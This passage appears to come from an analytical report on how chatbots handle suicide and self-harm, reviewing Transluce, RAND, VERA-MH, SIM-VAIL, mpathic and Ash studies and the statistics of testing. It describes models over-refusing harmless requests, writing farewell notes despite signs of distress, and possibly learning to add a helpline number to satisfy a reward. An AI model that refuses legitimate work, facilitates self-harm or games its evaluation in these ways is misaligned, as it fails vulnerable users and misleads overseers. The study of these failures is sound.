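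Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges with human labelling, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data on real use. It also published the transcripts, the judges' results and the grading rules, so other researchers can regrade the conversations. Regrading can show whether a judge applied a rule correctly, but not how a reply would have affected a real person.

Transluce discloses under its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, two of the companies whose models it tested. These were all unrestricted donations, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. It also bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. The published transcripts are probably a better safeguard than these rules, because critics can check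 them for favouritism.

### Older and newer models

The clearest figures are for delusions and mania, which GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%, depending on the model. Transluce reports that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users to human support significantly more often.

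Even if a model never endorsed suicide in 650 independent conversations, its true rate of doing so could be nearly 0.5%. The uncertainty here is larger, because the conversations reuse the same profiles and some are about psychosis or mania rather than suicide. The study also provides little evidence about the very long exchanges in which OpenAI has said its safeguards can weaken, because each conversation has only about ten replies.

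The improvement for ordinary users is harder to estimate. The older models' makers had already removed them from the consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through the developer interface. Other safeguards in the apps may have changed how those models behaved.

Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer than the developer interface for models it could compare in both settings, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. By contrast, in Anthropic's own results, the app's system prompt raised Claude Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The findings could both be right, because Transluce's covers several developers and also includes delusions and mania, while Anthropic's conversations had to be supportive throughout to pass. An app's prompt may also help much less with fiction than with an open disclosure.

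Axios reports that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing, farewell notes and similar tasks, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce reports in its own summary that models are still willing to write such fiction, but it describes only a "few remaining instances" of practical help with preparing for death, which tend to be tasks such as writing farewell notes to loved ones. Help with farewell notes therefore seems to be rarer than help with fiction, though more clearly dangerous.

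OpenAI told Axios that the study showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work underway. Anthropic welcomed such reports for showing where its safeguards work and where they can improve, and Google said that Gemini was continuing to improve. None of the quoted statements mentions fiction or farewell notes.

### Why writing tasks are difficult

According to Transluce, many of the remaining problems arise when models "engage a user's situation as a practical task to facilitate". Next-token prediction helps to explain why. The base model that received the pact story had to infer what kind of document it was continuing, whereas a user who asks for a letter has already specified that. Letters follow strong conventions, so after a greeting and a first affectionate line, a model can predict most of what comes next from the letter itself.

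The signs of danger may be elsewhere in the conversation, such as in the user's remark ten messages earlier about being a burden. That remark affects who might use the letter but hardly changes what a well-written letter contains, so a model can predict every word accurately without considering who might use it. Instruction training adds to the problem because raters usually prefer a reply that completes the task. Safety tuning therefore has to make the model take the earlier conversation into account before it starts writing.

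The remark is still in the text that the model receives, unlike a disclosure in a separate chat. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" the user's distress and still help with the task. A model might miss the distress, or notice it and write the letter anyway. More examples of indirect disclosures could help with the first failure, but the second requires training on what to do once the model has recognised the risk.

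Schwettmann also said that during the research, a friend showed her fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing for them, including a prediction of how Schwettmann herself might react. Including a real person is a reason to ask how much else in the story is real, but it isn't proof, since many novelists write about their friends.

Some people give these signs only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend before she died. In such cases, a model that treats a request only as a writing task may miss the only warning the person gives.

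Research methods can also overlook farewell notes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels messages in which users express an intention to harm themselves, and excludes song lyrics and documents addressed to someone other than the chatbot. The exclusion sensibly keeps sad songs from counting as disclosures, but it also means that a farewell note to a parent would not count on its own.

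*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) labels a message's intent separately from its communicative function, so the labels can describe a message that serves as a letter and also reveals a wish to die. Its 10,003 prompts cover indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm and distress in settings such as counselling chats and online forums. But each prompt tests a single reply, so the set isn't designed to test whether a model connects a letter with something the user said earlier.

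### Replies that help and harm at once

Axios reports that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in one reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the text they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply harmful text with no sign of concern, but it still gives someone preparing to die a finished farewell note.

A model can easily produce a mixed reply because an expression of concern limits what follows much less than a refusal does. After a phone number, the next sentence could plausibly be a direct question about suicide or the first line of the letter.

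Tests that only look for a helpline number miss this problem. Suppose that an older and a newer model each answer 100 requests for harmful writing from people in danger (the numbers are invented):

| What the reply contains | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpline only | 20 | 35 |
| Helpline and harmful text | 10 | 60 |
| Harmful text only | 65 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |

By the helpline measure, the model has improved from 30% to 95%, but the share of replies with harmful text has fallen only from 75% to 65%. If developers also used the helpline measure as a reward in training, the model could learn to add a phone number without changing anything else.

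Grading systems that give each reply a single label have a similar weakness. *NodeSyn* (2026) includes instructions for an automated judge that labels replies about self-harm as harmful, risky or safe. A safe reply has to offer specific and immediate help, use supportive language and avoid graphic detail. A reply that gives a helpline number followed by a gentle farewell note might meet all of those conditions. The instructions also forbid promoting or glamorising suicide, but a judge could easily decide that a quiet, loving letter does neither. The judge might also label a careful answer to a novelist as risky because it offers no helpline.

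Scoring help and harm separately shows when a model does well on one and badly on the other. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues score ten models this way in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which covers a much wider range of subjects, including learning and privacy. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the checks for it, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the checks for that. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for helpfulness and 38.6 for avoiding harm, so a test of helpfulness alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

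Chatbots don't always provide even the helpful part of a mixed reply. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

Two scores are still not enough to judge every reply. A bleak scene followed by a helpline number may be a good reply to a novelist, so a judge needs to know what the user revealed earlier before deciding whether the scene was harmful.

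### Good reasons to write about suicide

All of Transluce's simulated users were in crisis, so a model that refused every request for fiction about suicide would score very well on that behaviour. The test would not measure the drawbacks of those refusals for people who aren't in crisis. Anthropic's low refusal rates on harmless messages don't measure them either, because its tests class fiction as ambiguous.

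Refusing such requests could do considerable harm. Novelists write about suicide because it happens, and a truthful book may help readers who have lived through it. A woman whose brother died by suicide might want help with a letter to him, or with a eulogy that doesn't hide how he died. Someone with a terminal illness may want to write goodbye letters to their children, and a refusal with a suicide hotline number would hurt them.

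People who work in suicide prevention often write about suicide. A helpline may need practice conversations for new volunteers. Trainers use simulated patients, which are harder to build when safety rules stop a model from expressing despair. Transluce's own study relied on such fiction, since each of its simulated users was an invented person in crisis.

Personal accounts can also be useful to researchers. Beck and Singer (2026), in *Q&A*, discuss a study in which thousands of responses to a 2020 Reddit thread helped explain why people decide against suicide. A system that treated every such account as an emergency would hinder people who wanted to write one.

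A model still doesn't have to supply everything a writer asks for. A novel rarely needs practical detail about a death, and leaving it out protects both readers and the author. Cases are harder when there is no such detail and the only danger is that the text may be about the person asking.

### Company rules and an ambiguous request

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules leave much of how a model should handle suicide fiction to its own judgment. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant treats the author's request for the next scene as an instruction, but not a character's plea for help with dying. The model still has to judge how far it can safely help the author. Anthropic's crisis banner covers fiction too, but it doesn't determine what the model should write.

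Suppose a user has spent an evening working on a novel with an assistant. The main character, Anna, dies by suicide, and the user asks for the letter she leaves her sister. Earlier, while discussing a different chapter, the user said that they had barely slept for a week and that their own sister would be better off without them.

The request is ordinary on its own, but together with the earlier remark, it could be a request for a real farewell note. The letter is also riskier to write than most of the novel, because someone could use it unchanged outside the book. A chapter told from the sister's point of view a year later would be much less useful to someone preparing to die.

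The assistant could first respond to the remark by asking whether the user is having thoughts of suicide. It could also ask whether Anna's feelings are close to the user's own, who will read the letter, and what happens in the book afterwards. Only the first two questions address the risk directly. A novelist can probably answer the other two easily, even one who is in danger.

The answers don't carry equal weight. Say that the assistant puts the chance of danger at 5%, that 40% of people in danger would say yes to the direct question, and that 2% of people who aren't would also say yes:

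odds of danger after "yes" = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.40 / 0.02) ≈ 1.05

odds of danger after "no" = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.60 / 0.98) ≈ 0.03

A "yes" raises the chance from 5% to about 51%, while a "no" lowers it only to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but many people do hide suicidal thoughts. Even after a "no", the chance is above the earlier threshold of about 1% for sending a crisis response.

If the user says yes, the assistant should stop working on the letter, keep talking with them about what they have said, and help them reach another person. If they say no and explain that the remark came from exhaustion over a deadline, the assistant can go on helping with the book. It might suggest showing readers the sister's response instead of the full letter, because that is often stronger writing, and mention where to find support in case the week gets worse. If the user ignores the question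 and asks for the letter again, the assistant has more reason to withhold it and can ask again about the sister who would supposedly be better off.

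## Clinicians' ratings of chatbot replies

Transluce had clinicians define the behaviours its automated judges looked for. In other studies, clinicians have ranked users' questions by risk, rated the replies, or checked an automated judge's ratings. These studies mostly find that chatbots do well when the danger is obvious and worse when someone only hints at it. Very few measure what happens to people afterwards.

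### Questions ranked by risk

Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, led a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. The team wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated each for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The team used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels. They then put every question to three chatbots 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies gave specific information or deflected (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). The models, which date from October 2024, were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (404 Media, *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*).

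No chatbot ever directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions directly, while Gemini did so in 25% of cases. Between these extremes, the rate of direct answers followed the risk level much less closely. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and low-risk questions 73% of the time. But each risk level had only five questions, so a change in how ChatGPT responded to one of them could move that level's figure by up to 20 percentage points.

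A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. The medium-risk questions include one from a person who says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and a good reply would address that directly. ChatGPT often deflected low-risk requests for help, such as one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it did suggest a hotline, it gave an outdated number instead of 988.

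Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same questions to newer OpenAI models and to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Several of the researchers, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

| Clinicians' risk level | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
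| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89% | 93% | 92% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.1 was less cautious than the model it replaced. Nearly all of its direct answers at the very high level were to one question, which it answered 81 times out of 100. Without that question, GPT-5.1 would have looked almost perfect at this level.

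Ash avoided the riskiest questions but also deflected most of the harmless ones, a group that includes how to help a suicidal friend. People scored the original study, but an automated judge scored this rerun, so small differences between their results mean little.

### Messages from public datasets

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) used a larger and messier set of messages from 12 public datasets, which include counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o mini classified about 2,000 messages as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis, and five models answered each message three times. GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience. The table shows the share of replies that scored 1.

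| Model | All messages | Messages about self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The rates for all messages are low partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis, so an overall failure rate can mostly reflect how a model treats people who are not in danger. The self-harm rates come from only 139 messages, or 417 replies per model, but 73 of Grok 4 Fast's replies to them were harmful.

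GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, then suggested a professional. These replies typically scored 3, or "partially appropriate", which is much better than a harmful reply but still not good. About 27% of its replies to suicidal ideation scored in the middle of the scale, far more than for any other model. Many of the harmful replies from Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout began with a brief warning and then gave dangerous detail, much like the mixed replies in Transluce's study.

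Two human raters also scored a sample of the replies. Their scores were within one point of each other in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o mini's scores were within one point of theirs in 84%. GPT-4o mini was also one of the five models being rated, but it gave its own replies the lowest average score, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them.

### What happens over several messages

Those two studies each test a single reply. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) examines how replies change as someone discloses more. Its 43 participants, who were clinicians and trainees, played fictional clients in conversations with the open model OLMo 2 32B in July 2025. Each client sent seven messages, each revealing one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past stay in a psychiatric hospital. After every reply, the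 participant recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

Across 829 replies, the model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited the client to continue in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as conversations went on. After a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh. The model became more likely to name the risk over the same messages, so the decline was evidently not due to a failure to recognize the danger.

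Judd and colleagues consider this withdrawal a hazard in itself. Someone who has told a chatbot what they have told nobody else may take the withdrawal as rejection and stop looking for help. The study can't show how often that happens, because the clients were fictional. It also can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of more serious disclosures, because the disclosures grew more serious as the conversations got longer. A comparison with seven messages on a harmless subject would have helped to separate the two.

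Other models may behave differently. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports on a comparison of six models, run by the university where several of Judd's co-authors work. Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further conversation, while the other four rarely or never did.

An invitation to continue is only useful if the later replies are good. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of replies over several exchanges, using a system called SIM-VAIL. A model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or wanting the chatbot to romanticise their distress. Nine chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, talked to each kind of user three times, making 810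 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A judge model scored every exchange on 13 kinds of risk.

The chatbots' behaviour tended to become more concerning as the conversations went on, faster with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis and more gradually with depressed users. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe this as a loop. A depressed user says that nothing will get better, and the chatbot calls this understandable. The user feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot validates the withdrawal too. Each reply might seem kind on its own. When depressed users wanted their suffering romanticised, the chatbots' replies did more to enable self-harm. In some conversations, however, the risk rose and then fell.

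Part of the increase may come from the simulated users, who were told to test the chatbots' limits and may have written more extreme messages over time. Weilnhammer and colleagues also warn that reducing one kind of harm can worsen another. Their evidence for this is fairly weak, because a single scale from good to concerning replies accounts for 62% of the variation in the scores, and the next most important pattern accounts for less than 9%. One of the four authors works for Microsoft AI, but the study didn't test Microsoft's chatbot.

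Grok 3 was among the models with broadly concerning behaviour in this study, although it had readily invited further conversation in Sentio's study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, but it also played most or all of the simulated users, so it was responding to a copy of itself.

A test with human role players eases that doubt somewhat. In May 2026, the company mpathic released mPACT, a set of tests that includes 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Fifty clinicians designed them, and six models were tested (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Almost all the models had trouble with subtle signs of risk, and their advice tended to get worse in longer conversations. According to GeekWire, they generally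 avoided harm but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. mpathic acknowledges in its announcement, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), that it works directly with leading AI labs. Those labs pay for its advice on making their models safer, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### How VERA-MH works

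Clinicians can't read thousands of conversations every time a company updates its model. VERA-MH automates the work in three steps:

1. A language model plays a user, following a profile that clinicians wrote. The profile sets how much danger the user is in and how openly they talk about it.
2. The chatbot under test talks with this user for up to 20 turns.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads the conversation and fills in the same 30-item form that clinicians use.

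The scoring guide has five parts, and a reply's rating on each part depends only on its most serious problem there, so good sentences do not offset a harmful one.

Bentley and colleagues tested the method on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When GPT-4o was the judge, its agreement with the majority view of three clinicians was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. A majority view is steadier than one person's opinion, so the higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician. With the judge included as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

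The most common disagreement between two clinicians was also the widest, with one rating a reply "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The scoring rule probably contributes to this, because a clinician who notices one serious problem has to give the worst rating.

The four judge models missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. Agreement also appeared weaker when the user hinted at suicide than when they disclosed it openly. The simulated users didn't always hint when they were supposed to, and clinicians' ratings of how openly these users spoke matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. So the method is least reliable for indirect disclosures, which chatbots also handle worst.

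Automated judges may also rate replies too highly. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that, in an earlier study by McBain's team, three models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. When GPT-4o used the VERA-MH form, it was harsher than the clinicians as often as it was more lenient. A detailed form may therefore reduce this bias, although the two studies differ in other ways.

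In half of the 90 conversations, the GPT-4o judge found a serious failure to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. It found information about methods in only two. A test for dangerous information alone would have passed nearly all of them.

Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, might benefit if general-purpose chatbots look unsafe compared with professional care. But it has published the code, so anyone can repeat the test with other judges, and the validation has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

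### How many conversations a test needs

If a chatbot fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that a test of n independent conversations catches at least one failure is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails in one of every thousand conversations, a tester needs 693 conversations for a 50% chance of seeing a failure and 2,995 for a 95% chance. If the judge recognises only 80% of failures, the tester needs about 3,750 for a 95% chance of detecting one.

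The last column of this table uses the same formula to give the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time.

| Test | Cases per model | Failure rate a perfect score could hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bentley and colleagues | 30 | 9.5% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 90 | 3.3% |
| mpathic, if every model did every role play | 300 | 1.0% |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez, messages showing suicidal ideation | 380 | 0.8% |

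These tests can expose a bad model or a common weakness, but none of them could show that a model fails less than once in a thousand conversations. Distinguishing a model that fails once in a thousand conversations from one that fails twice takes even more data, about 23,500 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Repeating the same questions doesn't solve the problem. It shows how much a model's replies to each question vary, but finding the messages that cause failures requires testing different ones. Suppose a chatbot always fails on 1% of messages and never on the rest. Asking 30 randomly chosen questions 100 times each produces 3,000 replies, but there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 is one it fails on. Three thousand different messages would almost certainly include some that it fails on.

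The choice of prompts can also determine the result, so a company could truthfully publish very different figures for the same model. Stamatis and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a set of plainly unsafe prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and all 2,000 of its replies were safe. On another set, with ten prompts on suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, 44% of its replies were harmful.

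### Conversations with real users

Researchers who study real conversations don't have to guess what people will write. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to give crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can display a crisis banner.

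An automated judge flagged 800 conversations that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found real signs of risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those, and the remaining three all concerned self-injury rather than suicide.

If all 456 of the classifier's detections were correct, it missed about 15% of the risky conversations that the judge found, and the chatbot then missed about 4% of those. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources. At least in this product, two safeguards that work differently can therefore each catch risks that the other misses.

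Three misses in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%, but Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound. Nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If one in a thousand of those contained a missed risk, there would be 19 more misses. Psychologists could have estimated how many there were by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

The December result of no misses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the psychologists saw a conversation from that month only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of four runs. For September, one run was enough.

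The study counts a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, regardless of the quality of the rest of the reply. In one of the three failures, Ash gave no helpline number, but the user commented that the urge to self-harm had passed after talking to it. This shows that a user can report feeling better without receiving a helpline number, though one comment doesn't prove that the conversation helped.

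ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, has a similar alert but did worse in an independent test. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that it triggered its suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm. The test used invented cases, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for Ash.

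### Whether refusing or engaging helps people

There is very little evidence on how any of these replies affect people. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies of chatbots and suicide from 2021 to 2025. Many of them rated replies to invented cases or questions. Only one was a randomised trial, a small pilot of a purpose-built chatbot in emergency departments. The chatbot improved the delivery of recommended care, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it prevents suicide attempts.

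The review also includes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% of whom reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Elbarbary and colleagues consider the risk of bias high. The survey had no comparison group and could not include users who had died or who had quit the app because it made them feel worse.

None of this compares refusing with engaging, so the case against refusal relies on research into human care. Judd and colleagues cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. This makes a bare refusal look like a poor choice. But most of that care came from trained people who could follow up the next day, which a chatbot usually can't do.

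The evidence against long engagement is just as indirect. SIM-VAIL found that risk grew over ten exchanges, but its users were simulated. The lawsuits describe real people, but the claims about what caused the deaths are still allegations. Sentio leaves open whether a chatbot should keep talking or stop and insist on human help.

The two positions differ more on long conversations than on the first reply. Asking one direct question about suicide and then helping the person reach someone takes only a few exchanges and has the best support from clinical research. It carries little of the risk that builds up over a long conversation, but chatbots often leave it out. Hours of supportive conversation are much harder to defend, because nobody has shown that they are safe or effective for someone in crisis.

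Trials could help settle this, but they would be difficult because suicide is rare. The US rate in 2022 was 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people. Suppose the rate is ten times as high among people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and a better reply prevents a fifth of those deaths. A trial would need to follow about 250,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller trial could measure whether people contacted a service or had fewer suicidal thoughts a week later.

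Such a trial would also have to monitor for harm. According to the newsletter Inflection Weekly, a 2026 review by Sohn and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* found that 23 of 39 chatbot trials reported no systematic safety monitoring.
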